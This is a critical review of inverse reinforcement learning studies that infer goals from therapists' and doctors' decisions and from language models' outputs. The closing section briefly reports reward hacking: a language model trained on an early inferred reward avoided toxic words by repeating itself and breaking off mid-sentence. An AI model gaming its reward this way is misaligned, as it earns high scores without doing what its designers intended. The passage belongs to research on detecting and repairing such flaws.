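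The estimated dynamics add to the doubt. Smith counted how often each action led from one state to another, starting every count at one so that no transition would have zero probability. If this applied to all 500 possible next states, then for an action recorded ten times in a given state, only ten of the 510 counts would come from real observations. In the model, a push would then have an almost random effect, and the algorithm could learn very little about which positions the therapists were pushing towards.

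Therapists' descriptions of their aims could provide an independent check on an inferred reward. According to *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, experienced therapists advocate "assisting as needed", which means helping a patient complete a movement with as little manual assistance as possible. Smith's map cannot be tested against this aim, because its reward depends only on the position of the leg and so cannot include a penalty for helping. The thesis also presents only one map, which does not show whether the two therapists had different aims. Smith's main conclusion, that the Gaussian process is probably the best model of therapist assistance, is based entirely on reproduced behaviour.

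### A robot that learns when to help

Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing CARESSER*, inferred a therapist's reward to control a robot. Their patients had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment and practised sorting numbered tokens on an electronic board, finding five out of fifteen and placing them in order. The therapist, a psychologist, could offer seven levels of help, from telling the patient to take a turn to handing over the right token. The levels in between included encouragement, reminders of the rule and increasingly precise hints. Twenty-two patients completed six sessions with the therapist and, about a week later, six with the robot.

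The MDP has 36 states, which combine three stages of the exercise, four attempts at each token and three possible results of the patient's last move (correct, wrong or too slow). The features are the distance to the goal, the number of attempts, the level of help, the patient's action and the patient's reaction time. Maximum causal entropy IRL finds weights for these features, and the robot follows a policy computed from them.

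Six sessions with one patient contain few decisions, so Andriella and colleagues applied IRL to simulated sessions rather than directly to the recordings. They used the recordings and a questionnaire about each patient's abilities to build one probability model of the patient and another of the therapist, then simulated many sessions between the two. A rule written by the researchers makes the simulated therapist give less help when the simulated patient does better than that patient's usual level, and more help when the patient does worse. The inferred reward therefore partly reflects the researchers' choices as well as the therapist's.

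The therapist's direct influence also shrinks over time. After each session with the robot, the program updates both models, giving the new session a weight of 0.6 and everything earlier a weight of 0.4. By the sixth session it has done this five times, so the original human sessions and the questionnaire have a weight of 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. The rest comes from sessions in which the robot chose the help. The therapist still has some indirect influence, because the robot learned its first choices from the therapist, but the final reward can hardly be called the therapist's.

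The therapist rated the robot's choices of help on a five-point scale, and the average rating rose from 3.51 in the first session to 4.77 in the sixth. Patients averaged 9.4 attempts with the robot and 11.6 with the therapist, and their performance varied less from session to session with the robot. They found the robot's sessions more mentally demanding than the therapist's (6.27 out of 10, against 5.15). Patients always worked with the therapist first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Andriella and colleagues think this unlikely, because the patients already knew this type of exercise and had poor recall.

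None of the study's five hypotheses concerns the reward. The therapist rated the robot's behaviour, and the researchers measured how patients performed. The ratings are good evidence that this therapist approved of the robot, but weaker evidence that other therapists would, because this therapist had demonstrated the task and helped design the robot's behaviour.

The robot also gave a row, area or token hint, or handed over a token, in about 34 per cent of its interventions, compared with 41 per cent for the therapist. The therapist gave nearly full marks to a robot that helped less than the therapist had. Perhaps the patients needed less help by then, or perhaps the therapist would have liked to help less all along. A trustworthy set of weights might distinguish between these explanations, but Andriella and colleagues used IRL to avoid writing a reward by hand for each patient, which is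 difficult.

### What a patient's movements favour

Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord can help some people with spinal cord injuries regain movement, but clinicians need a way to tell whether a stimulation setting is working. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, Li and Burdick (2017) proposed measuring the setting's effect on the patient's reward. In their model, the reward of a pose combines the physician's instructions with the patient's preferences among poses, which depend on the injury, body weight and gravity. They argue that counting how often a patient adopts each pose is not enough, because a patient may pass through an unwanted pose on the way to another.

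Li and Burdick report six experiments, each with a different patient who sat on a box fitted with a force sensor. The patient moved in directions given by a physician, four for the first patient and eight for the others, while the sensor tracked the centre of pressure. Each patient did one session with stimulation through the skin and one without. They combined a 100 by 100 grid of positions with eight directions of movement, which gives 80,000 states. The features are the position and the direction. In the behavioural model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal long-run value.

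Most IRL methods would have to solve a huge reinforcement learning problem after every adjustment of the reward. Li and Burdick avoid this with a neural network f(s) that represents the reward of a state plus the discounted value of what follows. Since the best available future value can be computed from f as well, the reward comes out by subtraction:

r(s) = f(s) − γ maxₐ E[ f(s′) | s, a ]

They estimate that their method takes about a minute where others would take two to four weeks.

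A patient's recovery score is the correlation between the inferred reward and an ideal reward, over the states the patient visited, so here the conclusion does depend on the inferred reward. For each instruction, the ideal reward is 1 for moving exactly in the instructed direction, 0 for moving at right angles to it and −1 for moving the opposite way. Because the ideal reward comes from the physician's instructions, it is independent of the patient's movements.

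Stimulation raised the score in 20 of the 44 combinations of patient and direction and lowered it in the other 24. Some scores are hard to believe. For example, when the physician asked the first patient to move backward, the correlation was −0.98 without stimulation and −1.00 with it, which, taken literally, means the patient wanted almost exactly the opposite of what the physician had asked for.

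In the same year, *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) used a different algorithm to analyse what appear to be the same six experiments. The algorithm assumes that each patient has a baseline reward that changes as little as possible from one instructed direction to the next, so data from every direction help to estimate the reward for each one. In simulations with a known reward, this assumption improved accuracy. With this algorithm, the scores for the first patient's backward movement were 0.26 without stimulation and 0.49 with it.

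| Patient | Directions | Improved with stimulation, first analysis | Improved with stimulation, second analysis | Analyses agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 44 | 20 | 23 | 25 |

The two analyses agree in 25 of the 44 cases on whether stimulation helped, and coin flips would agree in about 22. If the recordings are the same, the disagreement must come from the algorithms and data preparation. A clinician couldn't safely choose a stimulation setting from either set of scores. Li and Burdick say only that the effect varies with direction, and leave the clinical interpretation to physicians.

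One of Li and Burdick's simulations suggests a possible cause. In a small grid world with a known reward, the neural network's reward became more accurate at first and then less accurate, even though its fit to the behaviour kept improving. Researchers can stop training when accuracy peaks in a simulation because they know the true reward, but nobody knows a patient's true reward. Li and Burdick ran the first clinical analysis for a fixed 10,000 updates.

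Both analyses also assume that each action leads to one particular state with certainty, so a patient who chooses to lean right always moves right. But a patient with a spinal cord injury may try to lean right and fail. In the model, this failure would look like a preference for staying put, and if stimulation then restored some muscle control, the improvement would look like a change in preference.

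This may not matter much for scoring recovery, because a clinician mainly wants to know whether the patient can follow the instruction. But the clinician could measure that more simply, without IRL, by averaging how closely the patient's movements match the instructed direction. Li and Burdick don't report that score, so it's unclear what the inferred reward adds.

Two children with cerebral palsy can walk in a similar way and still need different treatment. In *Improving Clinical Care of Pediatric Cerebral Palsy Patients with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schrum and Gombolay suspect that this is partly because the children's bodies optimise different things, such as low energy use or symmetry between the legs. A therapist who knew that a child's gait was minimising asymmetry could choose techniques that help with it. Schrum and Gombolay propose applying maximum-entropy IRL to recordings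 of each child's joint movements and muscle activity. They would model the child's physical limits, such as weak calf muscles, separately in a simulated body so that weakness would not look like a preference.

So far they report only that a simulated body has learned to walk, with normal calves and with weak ones. They haven't yet inferred a reward for any child, but they describe an earlier experiment by Jeng and colleagues that suggests how to check such a reward. Jeng's team had children walk at their preferred stride rate and then at faster and slower ones, and measured changes in physiological cost, asymmetry and variability. Anything a child's gait minimises should be lowest near the preferred rate. If IRL gave symmetry a large weight for a child whose gait was equally symmetrical at every rate, there would be good reason to distrust that weight.

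Even a correct weight would describe what the child's gait optimises at present. The child and the parents may want something else from therapy.

### Copying a therapist's forces without a reward

In *Learning Varying Physical Therapist-Patient Interactions for Robot-mediated Upper Limb Task-Specific Training*, Loh, Crocher and colleagues (2026) instead use behavioural cloning to map the position and speed of a patient's joints to the torque that the therapist applies. They recruited physiotherapy students who took turns playing therapist and patient, and analysed 14 pairs. The "patients" acted out three levels of disability after a stroke, each with its own task: reaching for a cup, moving food with a spoon, or pouring water from a jug. Each task had six variations, such as a nearer or farther cup, and each pair repeated every variation four times.

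Loh and colleagues compared two methods. The simpler one is a look-up table, which finds the recorded posture and speed closest to the current ones and applies the torque recorded with them. The other is a statistical model that describes movement relative to key points in the task, such as the posture in which the hand reaches the cup, and shifts the whole pattern when those points move. They trained both on four of the task's six variations and tested them on the other two and on unused repetitions of the first four.

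The main measure is the percentage of the time that the predicted torque stays between the highest and lowest torque in the therapist's four repetitions. It was about 68 per cent for variations in the training data and 52 to 56 per cent for new ones. For comparison, if a therapist's repetitions vary independently, a fifth would fall within the range of the other four only 60 per cent of the time, although a model that predicts the middle of the range should do better. The statistical model was slightly better than the table on new variations and slightly worse on familiar ones, and it predicted peak torque poorly.

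Copying can therefore carry over to a moved cup or a fuller jug without any reward, at least in this setting. The setting was quite artificial, since the students could touch their partners only on three rigid cuffs, and several said they would rather have supported the elbow or wrist. No robot applied the predicted forces to anyone.

The Arizona State group seems to have chosen the same route after Smith's thesis. In *Learning Post-Stroke Gait Training Strategies by Modeling Patient-Therapist Interaction*, Rezayat Sorkhabadi, Smith and colleagues (2023) again learned from therapists' manual help with walking. Loh and colleagues list the method as an impedance model, which converts joint movement into torque. Skysong Innovations, which offers the university's work for licensing, nevertheless advertises a model of therapists' high-level behaviour and lists "advanced understanding" of their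 strategies among its benefits. An accurate model of what therapists do can teach people something about their strategies, but it does not contain the goals behind them.

The therapist's goals become important when a device can't reproduce everything the therapist did. Loh and colleagues' model predicts torques for ten joint movements from the trunk to the wrist. A robot that can drive only the shoulder and elbow has to omit some of these torques, and the map from movement to torque provides no basis for choosing which to sacrifice.

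### Asking for the goal directly

A clinic can also find out what people want by asking them. In *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation*, Liew, Cotton and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which the clinician and the patient write the reward function together. They choose the outcomes that matter to the patient and decide how to weight them, for example hand function relative to function nearer the shoulder, or early improvement relative to lasting improvement. They can also set firm limits, such as a maximum amount of practice in a fortnight.

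The program then searches for a treatment plan that scores well. It needs a model of how the patient would respond to each plan, which Liew and colleagues call a digital twin. The search can be very large, since deciding each week for 26 weeks whether to give just one treatment produces about 67 million possible plans. The clinician and patient look at the recommended plan and its predicted results, change the weights if they don't like them, and run the search again.

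This approach gives the patient a direct say, whereas a therapist's records contain at most the therapist's idea of what the patient wants. It also avoids assumptions about how choices reveal preferences. But it brings back the hand-tuning of weights that Abbeel and Ng turned to IRL to avoid. In a clinic, this tuning has some value of its own, because the clinician and the patient have to discuss their goals.

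The patient model is the bigger obstacle because it requires large, varied datasets on treatments and outcomes, which Liew and colleagues say do not yet exist.

An analyst could combine inference with asking the therapist directly. Suppose past sessions imply that a therapist gives up one unit of function to spare the patient one unit of discomfort. The analyst could show the therapist what this trade-off implies for a few cases and ask whether it seems right. The inferred weight would give them a starting point for discussion, and the therapist's answer would provide an independent check, which most of these studies lack.

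### What a therapist's reward would be good for

Suppose that a patient's knee would miss its target position by e degrees without help, and that each unit of torque u from the therapist removes one degree of error. A reward that covers both the remaining error and the help could be

−(e − u)² − λu²

where λ is the weight on giving less help. The best torque is u = e / (1 + λ). A therapist with λ = 1 corrects half the error, and one with λ = 3 corrects a quarter of it. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* describes robots that work on a similar principle, except that the cost function is specified in advance. The robot reduces both the error and its own effort, which makes it "lazy" and leaves the patient to do as much as possible.

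An estimate of λ would help a clinic compare therapists, because their aims differ only if λ does. A therapist with a constant λ will still push harder when the patient tires and e grows. The torque of Smith's two therapists changed in opposite directions during their sessions, which could therefore reflect different changes in e rather than different strategies. Estimating λ is difficult, though, because e is the error the patient would have made without help, and nobody observes that while the therapist is helping.

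Knowing λ could also help trainees, because they could work out how hard to push the next patient's leg, which they couldn't do by memorising the torque an expert used on one patient. Clinics have other ways to compare therapists. Smith describes an earlier study of step training in which a rehabilitation expert rated trainers' performance from video. Patients extended their knees better and dragged their toes less with the more skilled trainers.

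A manager might also use inferred weights to look for neglected goals. If the weight on discomfort were close to zero, the manager would have reason to talk to the therapists, but not yet to blame them. Perhaps the available exercises hardly differed in discomfort, or the therapists dealt with it by talking to patients, which no feature recorded. The features may also omit a goal. Smith left sideways support out of the data because the knee brace can't provide it, so the resulting map doesn't measure how much the therapists cared about balance.

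The case for using an inferred reward with a new device is strong in principle, but the reward can lead to the wrong design. Suppose a therapist's record gives λ = 1. The therapist may be limiting effort because pushing a leg for long periods is tiring, which Smith mentions as a limit on session length. A robot doesn't get tired, so its designer should then set λ to zero and let it correct the whole error. But the therapist may instead want the patient to do half the work, in which case the robot should keep λ = 1. Because the record and the inferred weight are the same in both cases, the designer would have to ask the therapist, or watch what the therapist does with a tool that makes pushing easier.

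An inferred reward cannot show which treatment works best. A clinic could not learn from even an exact value of λ whether patients who receive half the correction walk better three months later than patients who receive all of it. Therapists choose what they believe will help, and IRL infers the reward from those choices even when the beliefs are mistaken.

A robot that had learned a therapist's reward perfectly would still need to be tested in a trial, because evidence about what works has to come from patients' results. *Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction* (2025) compared two kinds of training in eight people with long-term effects of stroke, each of whom tried both. One was conventional training guided by a therapist. In the other, the therapist and the patient each wore a motorised frame on their legs, and virtual springs linked the frames so that each could feel the other's movements.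 Loh and colleagues cite this work as evidence of better recovery in the leg joints than with conventional therapy. They also cite reviews of 24 clinical studies in which task-specific training with robots was not substantially better than conventional training, even though robots can deliver more practice.

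## Using inferred rewards to explain decisions in hospitals and language models

In the rehabilitation studies, which had few patients, researchers could talk to the therapists. Researchers studying intensive care have detailed records of tens of thousands of patients but mostly can't reach the doctors who treated them. They also can't ethically withhold a drug from a critically ill patient to see what the doctor will do instead, so they have to infer from the records what the doctors were trying to achieve.

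### Taking patients off a ventilator

Doctors who take a patient off a ventilator too early may have to put the breathing tube back, and doctors who wait too long expose the patient to complications. They also have to choose a dose of sedative. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer how doctors trade off these risks. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They selected 707 admissions in which doctors used the sedative propofol, and divided each stay into ten-minute steps.

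The state has 13 measurements, including heart rate, oxygen saturation, age and whether the patient is on the ventilator. The eight actions combine being on or off the ventilator with four levels of sedation. Yu and colleagues specified seven reward components with guidance from clinicians and used IRL only to find the weights.

| Weight | What it rewards or penalises | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
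| C₁ | Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity in a normal range | 0.26 |
| C₂ | Sudden changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 |
| C₃ | Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C₄ | Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| C₅ | Being off it when oxygen measures are outside safe limits (penalty) | 0.08 |
| C₆ | Another step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C₇ | Putting the patient back on it (penalty) | 0.02 |

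The researchers first tried Abbeel and Ng's matching method, but it never converged on a policy. They attribute this to the features, whose totals depend on how long a patient stays and how often doctors insert the tube. Both vary with factors such as bed shortages, which have little to do with the doctors' expertise.

They then turned to Bayesian IRL, which treats the weights as uncertain and calculates how probable the recorded actions are under a given set of weights. Their behavioural model, like Li and Burdick's, makes better actions more likely but not certain. The program takes a random walk through possible weights, solves a reinforcement learning problem at each step, and tends to move towards weights that make the recorded actions more probable.

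To test the inferred weights, Yu and colleagues computed the best policy for them and counted how often it agreed with doctors in 141 other admissions. It chose the same combination of ventilation and sedation 53.9 per cent of the time. A policy that gave all seven components equal weight agreed 53.5 per cent of the time, and policies for three random sets of weights agreed between 14.1 and 23.5 per cent of the time. The comparison therefore rules out some weights, but it hardly separates the inferred ones from equal ones. This is too little evidence to conclude that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to limiting time on the ventilator.

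The policy agreed with doctors on 99.7 per cent of ventilator decisions, but a rule that never changed the ventilator's status would probably do about as well. Each test patient contributed more than a thousand ten-minute steps on average, and doctors rarely change the status more than a few times. On sedation, the policy agreed with doctors 63.4 per cent of the time when the patient had needed the breathing tube more than once, which Yu and colleagues classify as non-expert care, and only 44.5 per cent of the time in the cases they classify as expert.

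The largest weight, C₆, may have the opposite meaning from the one described in the paper. The paper calls it a penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but C₆ has a plus sign in the formula, so it rewards staying on. The results fit the formula better than the description. In all three random sets of weights, C₆ was smaller than C₄, the reward for staying off, and the policies agreed with fewer than half of the doctors' ventilator decisions. In the equal and inferred sets, C₆ was at least as large as C₄, and agreement was above 99 per cent. If the formula is right, the doctors' choices favour keeping patients on the ventilator.

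### Goals as curves

Doctors want most measurements to stay in a middle range, such as a temperature between 36 and 38 degrees. A reward that is a weighted sum of raw measurements can't express this, because it can only rise or fall steadily with temperature. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, therefore learn a separate curve for each measurement and add them up:

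r = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Statisticians call this a generalised additive model. Anyone can plot the curves and see which values the reward favours.

The measurements x are those expected after treatment, instead of the patient's current ones. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, because they expect the pressure to recover. The inferred goal might then be "keep pressure above 65", which could also guide treatment in a hospital that uses other drugs.

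This requires a model of how each patient would have responded to treatments they didn't receive. Doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and these patients also fare worst, so a naive model could make the treatment look harmful. Chang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each record by P(a) / π(a | h), the overall frequency of the treatment divided by its estimated probability given the patient's history. If doctors give a drug 20 per cent of the time, a patient who received it has a weight of 0.25 if their estimated probability of receiving it was 80 per cent, and a weight of 2 if it was 10 per cent. They then fit the curves by adversarial training, much as Fu and colleagues did.

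They first tested the method in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where they could set the true reward. When the true reward consisted of curves, the method scored −0.894 on average, close to the expert's −0.883, while a version restricted to straight lines scored −6.449. The method's curves were also closer to the true ones than those of any competing method. However, the method was given the simulator's exact dynamics, which no hospital could supply.

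In another test, the true reward consisted of straight lines and the discount factor was 0.5. The straight-line version scored 0.343, almost the same as the expert's 0.345, but it reversed the effect of glucose.

Chang and colleagues found the same thing with real patients, using 9,404 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III to study the treatment of low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors. The straight-line version agreed with 74.8 per cent of the doctors' decisions and the curved version with 74.7 per cent. In the curved version, the reward rises once mean arterial pressure passes 65 and falls after 100, which matches a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. It also drops when lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, goes above 2. The straight-line version gives higher rewards for higher lactate and for a deeper coma. Chang and colleagues think that when a straight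 line can't fit one measurement, the model compensates by reversing the sign of another.

The curves' agreement with guidelines is evidence from outside the record, and Yu and colleagues' weights had no such support. But the curves also give a high reward to a systolic pressure of 200 and a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues call the first an artefact and say the second should not be rewarded, and they are surely right. Still, a reader who trusts the curves only where they match the guidelines will learn little beyond what the guidelines contain.

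The 74.7 per cent accuracy is also weak evidence for the curves. Early in training, an extra term keeps the policy close to a direct copy of the doctors' behaviour, and without it accuracy fell to 12.9 per cent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such a term can produce good accuracy by itself.

### When the doctor saw something the database omits

The correction for sicker patients works only if the database contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors see how a patient looks and hear what the nurses report, and much of this is never recorded in it.

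Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a hypothetical example to show how missing data can mislead IRL. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly, but the database does not include blood pressure. An analyst who runs ordinary IRL on this database will conclude that B is the better treatment and that 25 per cent of doctors make a mistake. Under the soft-optimal model, B's reward would exceed A's by log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1.

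The data fit both explanations equally well. An analyst who trusts the database will blame the doctors, and one who trusts the doctors will suspect the database. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for their decisions to look optimal. They measure this as follows:

1. Fit one reward r̄ to all patients by maximum causal entropy IRL, using only the recorded measurements, and freeze it.
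2. Choose K centres μₖ among the recorded states.
3. Give each patient n a personal bonus or penalty z for each action near each centre, so that the reward becomes r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ.
4. Adjust the bonuses until the patient's treatments look nearly optimal, while penalising their total size.
5. Average the total size over all patients.

The function κ equals 1 at a centre and falls towards 0 with distance, so each bonus affects only states similar to its centre. In the example, A would become the better choice for the patients who received it only with a bonus of more than 1.1.

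Three details make the total size of the bonuses meaningful. The bonuses enter the reward directly, because otherwise the program could shrink them and multiply the result by a large number. Step 4 penalises any change in the predictions for a patient without bonuses, so the program can't improve its fit in some other way. The penalty counts each bonus once per patient rather than once per hour, because a single missing fact can influence many decisions.

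Benac and colleagues first tried this on simulated navigation, where a hidden fact determined whether the agent should turn left or right. The average size was 1.2 when one hidden fact governed one turn, 1.1 when it governed two turns, and 2.7 when each of two turns had its own hidden fact. The size therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of decisions it affected.

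They then simulated monthly chemotherapy decisions for 500 patients with a slow-growing brain tumour and hid some measurements from the program. Finally, they took 1,684 intensive-care admissions for low blood pressure from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The percentages below are the share of treatment decisions that each model reproduced.

| Data | Information available | Ordinary IRL | With bonuses | Average size |
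|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Two tissue measurements and the month | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

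The bonuses grew as Benac and colleagues hid more useful measurements, but adding weak predictors to the intensive-care data made almost no difference. In the simulator, the largest bonuses appeared around the months when ordinary IRL made most of its mistakes. An analyst could use the bonuses to find decisions that the recorded data don't explain.

The rise from 63.2 to 89.4 per cent does not show better prediction, because the program fits its adjustable numbers to the same decisions it then reproduces. With 30 centres and four possible actions, each patient has 120 of these numbers, while the average patient has only about 60 recorded decisions, although the penalty keeps most of the numbers near zero.

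Large bonuses don't prove that information is missing, either. A doctor who made mistakes, or who had different aims from colleagues, would also need bonuses to look optimal. The figure of 5.63 therefore measures how much information must be missing if the doctors were nearly optimal. The method gives an analyst a reason to distrust the shared reward but doesn't repair it, so in the example that reward would still favour Treatment B. Benac and colleagues suggest responding by improving data collection or using more caution.

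### Explaining decisions without a reward

Some researchers think a reward is the wrong kind of explanation. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021) object that a reward describes a whole task and explains little about any particular decision. To derive a decision from a reward, an analyst usually also has to assume that the doctor plans optimally and understands how the illness behaves. They prefer to describe how doctors interpret evidence and at what point they act on it.

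Their model, called INTERPOLE, has two parts. The doctor holds a belief b, a probability for each condition the patient might have, and updates it after each action a and test result z:

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) T(s′ | s, a) O(z | a, s′)

T is how the doctor thinks the illness progresses, and O is how likely the doctor thinks each result is in each condition. Both may be wrong, because they describe the doctor's thinking and not the real illness. Each action also has a typical belief μₐ, and the doctor is likeliest to choose the action whose typical belief is closest to the current one:

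π(a | b) ∝ exp( −η ‖b − μₐ‖² )

A larger η means more consistent choices. The model infers T, O, η and the typical beliefs together from the record.

For example, suppose the typical belief for ordering a brain scan is a 70 per cent chance of impairment, and for not ordering one it is 10 per cent. The boundary is halfway between them, at 40 per cent. Two doctors share this boundary, and each initially gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of impairment. The patient then does badly on a memory test. One doctor thinks such a result is four times as likely in impaired patients, which raises the chance to 50 per cent, so he orders a scan. The other thinks it is only twice as likely, which raises the chance to 33 per cent, so he doesn't order one. The model explains the disagreement by how the doctors interpret the test, without referring to what either wants. Hüyük and colleagues applied it to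 simulated and real records of Alzheimer's diagnosis.

If-then rules are even easier to read. *Logic-Logit* (2026) learns such rules for doctors' choices among 14 sepsis treatments in MIMIC-IV. One rule for norepinephrine, a vasopressor, applies when diastolic pressure is at most 59 and the blood's clotting time is above 12.6 seconds. Low pressure is an obvious reason to give the drug. Slow clotting is more likely a sign of severe illness than a reason to give norepinephrine in particular. So a readable rule can describe decisions accurately without listing the doctor's reasons.

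Interpretable policies work better than rewards when blood pressure is missing from the data. The policy would be that doctors give B to three-quarters of patients and A to the rest, which is true, if incomplete, and doesn't imply that any doctor made a mistake. Inferring a reward does imply mistakes, because it assumes that all the doctors pursued the same reward with the same information.

Which kind of explanation is more useful depends on the question. A manager who wants to know why one patient had a scan and a similar patient did not needs the doctors' beliefs and boundaries. These also help a hospital check whether its doctors trust a particular test too much. But the model takes the 40 per cent boundary as given. It doesn't explain why the doctors chose that figure, which may be because scans are expensive or because they fear missing a case. It also can't predict where the boundary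 would move if scans became cheaper. To answer those questions, the manager needs an estimate of the doctors' reward.

### Selected decisions and clinical notes

An analyst can also choose which parts of the record to focus on. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) studied 78 children on machines that take over the work of the heart or lungs. In most hours clinicians change nothing, so a program that always predicted "no change" would appear accurate. Their program, which does not infer a reward, therefore uses one model to predict whether a change will occur and another, trained only on hours with a change, to predict its direction.

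The records don't list the clinicians' actions, so Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues assume a clinician acted whenever one of four quantities changes by more than a set amount within an hour. Clinicians directly set only one of the four, the fraction of oxygen in the gas supply. The other three, such as the oxygen level in the child's blood, can also change because the child gets better or worse, so the program may be predicting changes in the illness as well as the treatment.

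The most developed version of the method in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) gives a decision more weight if it contributed to a good outcome and if experts and non-experts handled that situation differently. This version predicted decisions better than methods that copy all decisions equally, in three sets of hospital records and one set from a tutoring program. Adding lower-quality demonstrations without ranking them made the results of an earlier version worse.

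Islam distinguishes a ranking, which determines which observed decisions a program should trust, from a reward, which determines what it should pursue. The weights could help a hospital identify the decisions that matter most. However, they rely partly on outcomes, and a patient can die even after a good decision.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from doctors' notes instead of their actions. They used a language model to score the discharge summaries of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, from 1 (rapid deterioration and death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). On a sample of 150 summaries, the model's scores agreed with clinicians' scores almost as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Tan and colleagues then fitted a reward for each state and treatment, so that patients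 with higher scores would have higher total reward. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which developers of language models also use to turn comparisons into scores.

The inferred reward correlated with the number of days alive without organ support at 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival. As expected, the survival reward correlated more strongly with mortality. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients, the correlations fell to almost zero. They also computed a treatment policy from their reward. Patients whose doctors followed it more closely recovered better, and records from Amsterdam showed the same pattern, but more weakly. This association may not be causal, because patients whose treatment departed from the policy may have been harder to treat for reasons the data don't capture.

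This approach doesn't infer goals from choices, so it doesn't need to assume that doctors choose well. But a discharge summary describes the patient's outcome and may not record what the doctor was trying to achieve. The researchers also wrote the five-point scale, so the reward partly reflects their view of a good recovery. The approach is better suited to planning treatment than to explaining past decisions.

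### Recovering a language model's training goal

Researchers can't check a reward inferred from an intensive-care doctor's decisions against the doctor's true reward, but they can train a language model on a reward they chose and then test whether IRL recovers it from the model's outputs. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward was the output of a classifier that detects toxic (abusive or offensive) text.

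The trained model then served as the demonstrator. For each prompt, its answer was the good example and the untrained model's answer was the bad one. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent an answer inside the original language model. Reward training adjusts these weights so that good answers score higher than bad ones, with a double penalty whenever a bad answer scores higher.

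On 500 labelled sentences, the inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. This was slightly better than the classifier that had served as the true reward, so a perfect copy of the true reward would have scored lower. The test therefore measures how well the inferred reward detects toxicity. In a simpler experiment with one-adjective completions, Joselowitz and colleagues compared the two rewards directly and found a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean that both ranked the completions in the same order.

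The inferred reward was also used to train a new model. The table gives the probability of a toxic answer to a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before reward training | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model is a weak test, because even the true reward barely reduced its toxicity.

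Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's inferred reward during training. Eight of them classified text similarly well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly punished toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference. But the model had been trained with only one reward, so the variety more plausibly reflects how little the model's outputs reveal about that reward.

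*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping team, treats that variety as uncertainty and estimates a probability distribution over the reward's weights. The team divides the pairs of answers into five batches and uses the result from each as the starting point for the next. The distribution narrows with each batch.

They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the average reward after each batch. With the reward from the first batch, the model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off mid-sentence. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. With the rewards from later batches, answers stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Training on a reward is a more demanding check than classifying existing text, because the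 model will find and exploit errors in the reward.

The narrowing is less convincing. Bou and colleagues report a far narrower distribution from five batches than from a single round, at similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating produces the same distribution whether the data is processed all at once or in batches, so if both runs used the same pairs, the extra confidence came from their approximation, not the data.

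Other researchers are refining the approach. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on the pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or can barely separate, and report better results than earlier IRL methods on the same kind of task. *IR³* (2026) describes how to break an inferred reward into parts and then find and repair those that encourage reward hacking.

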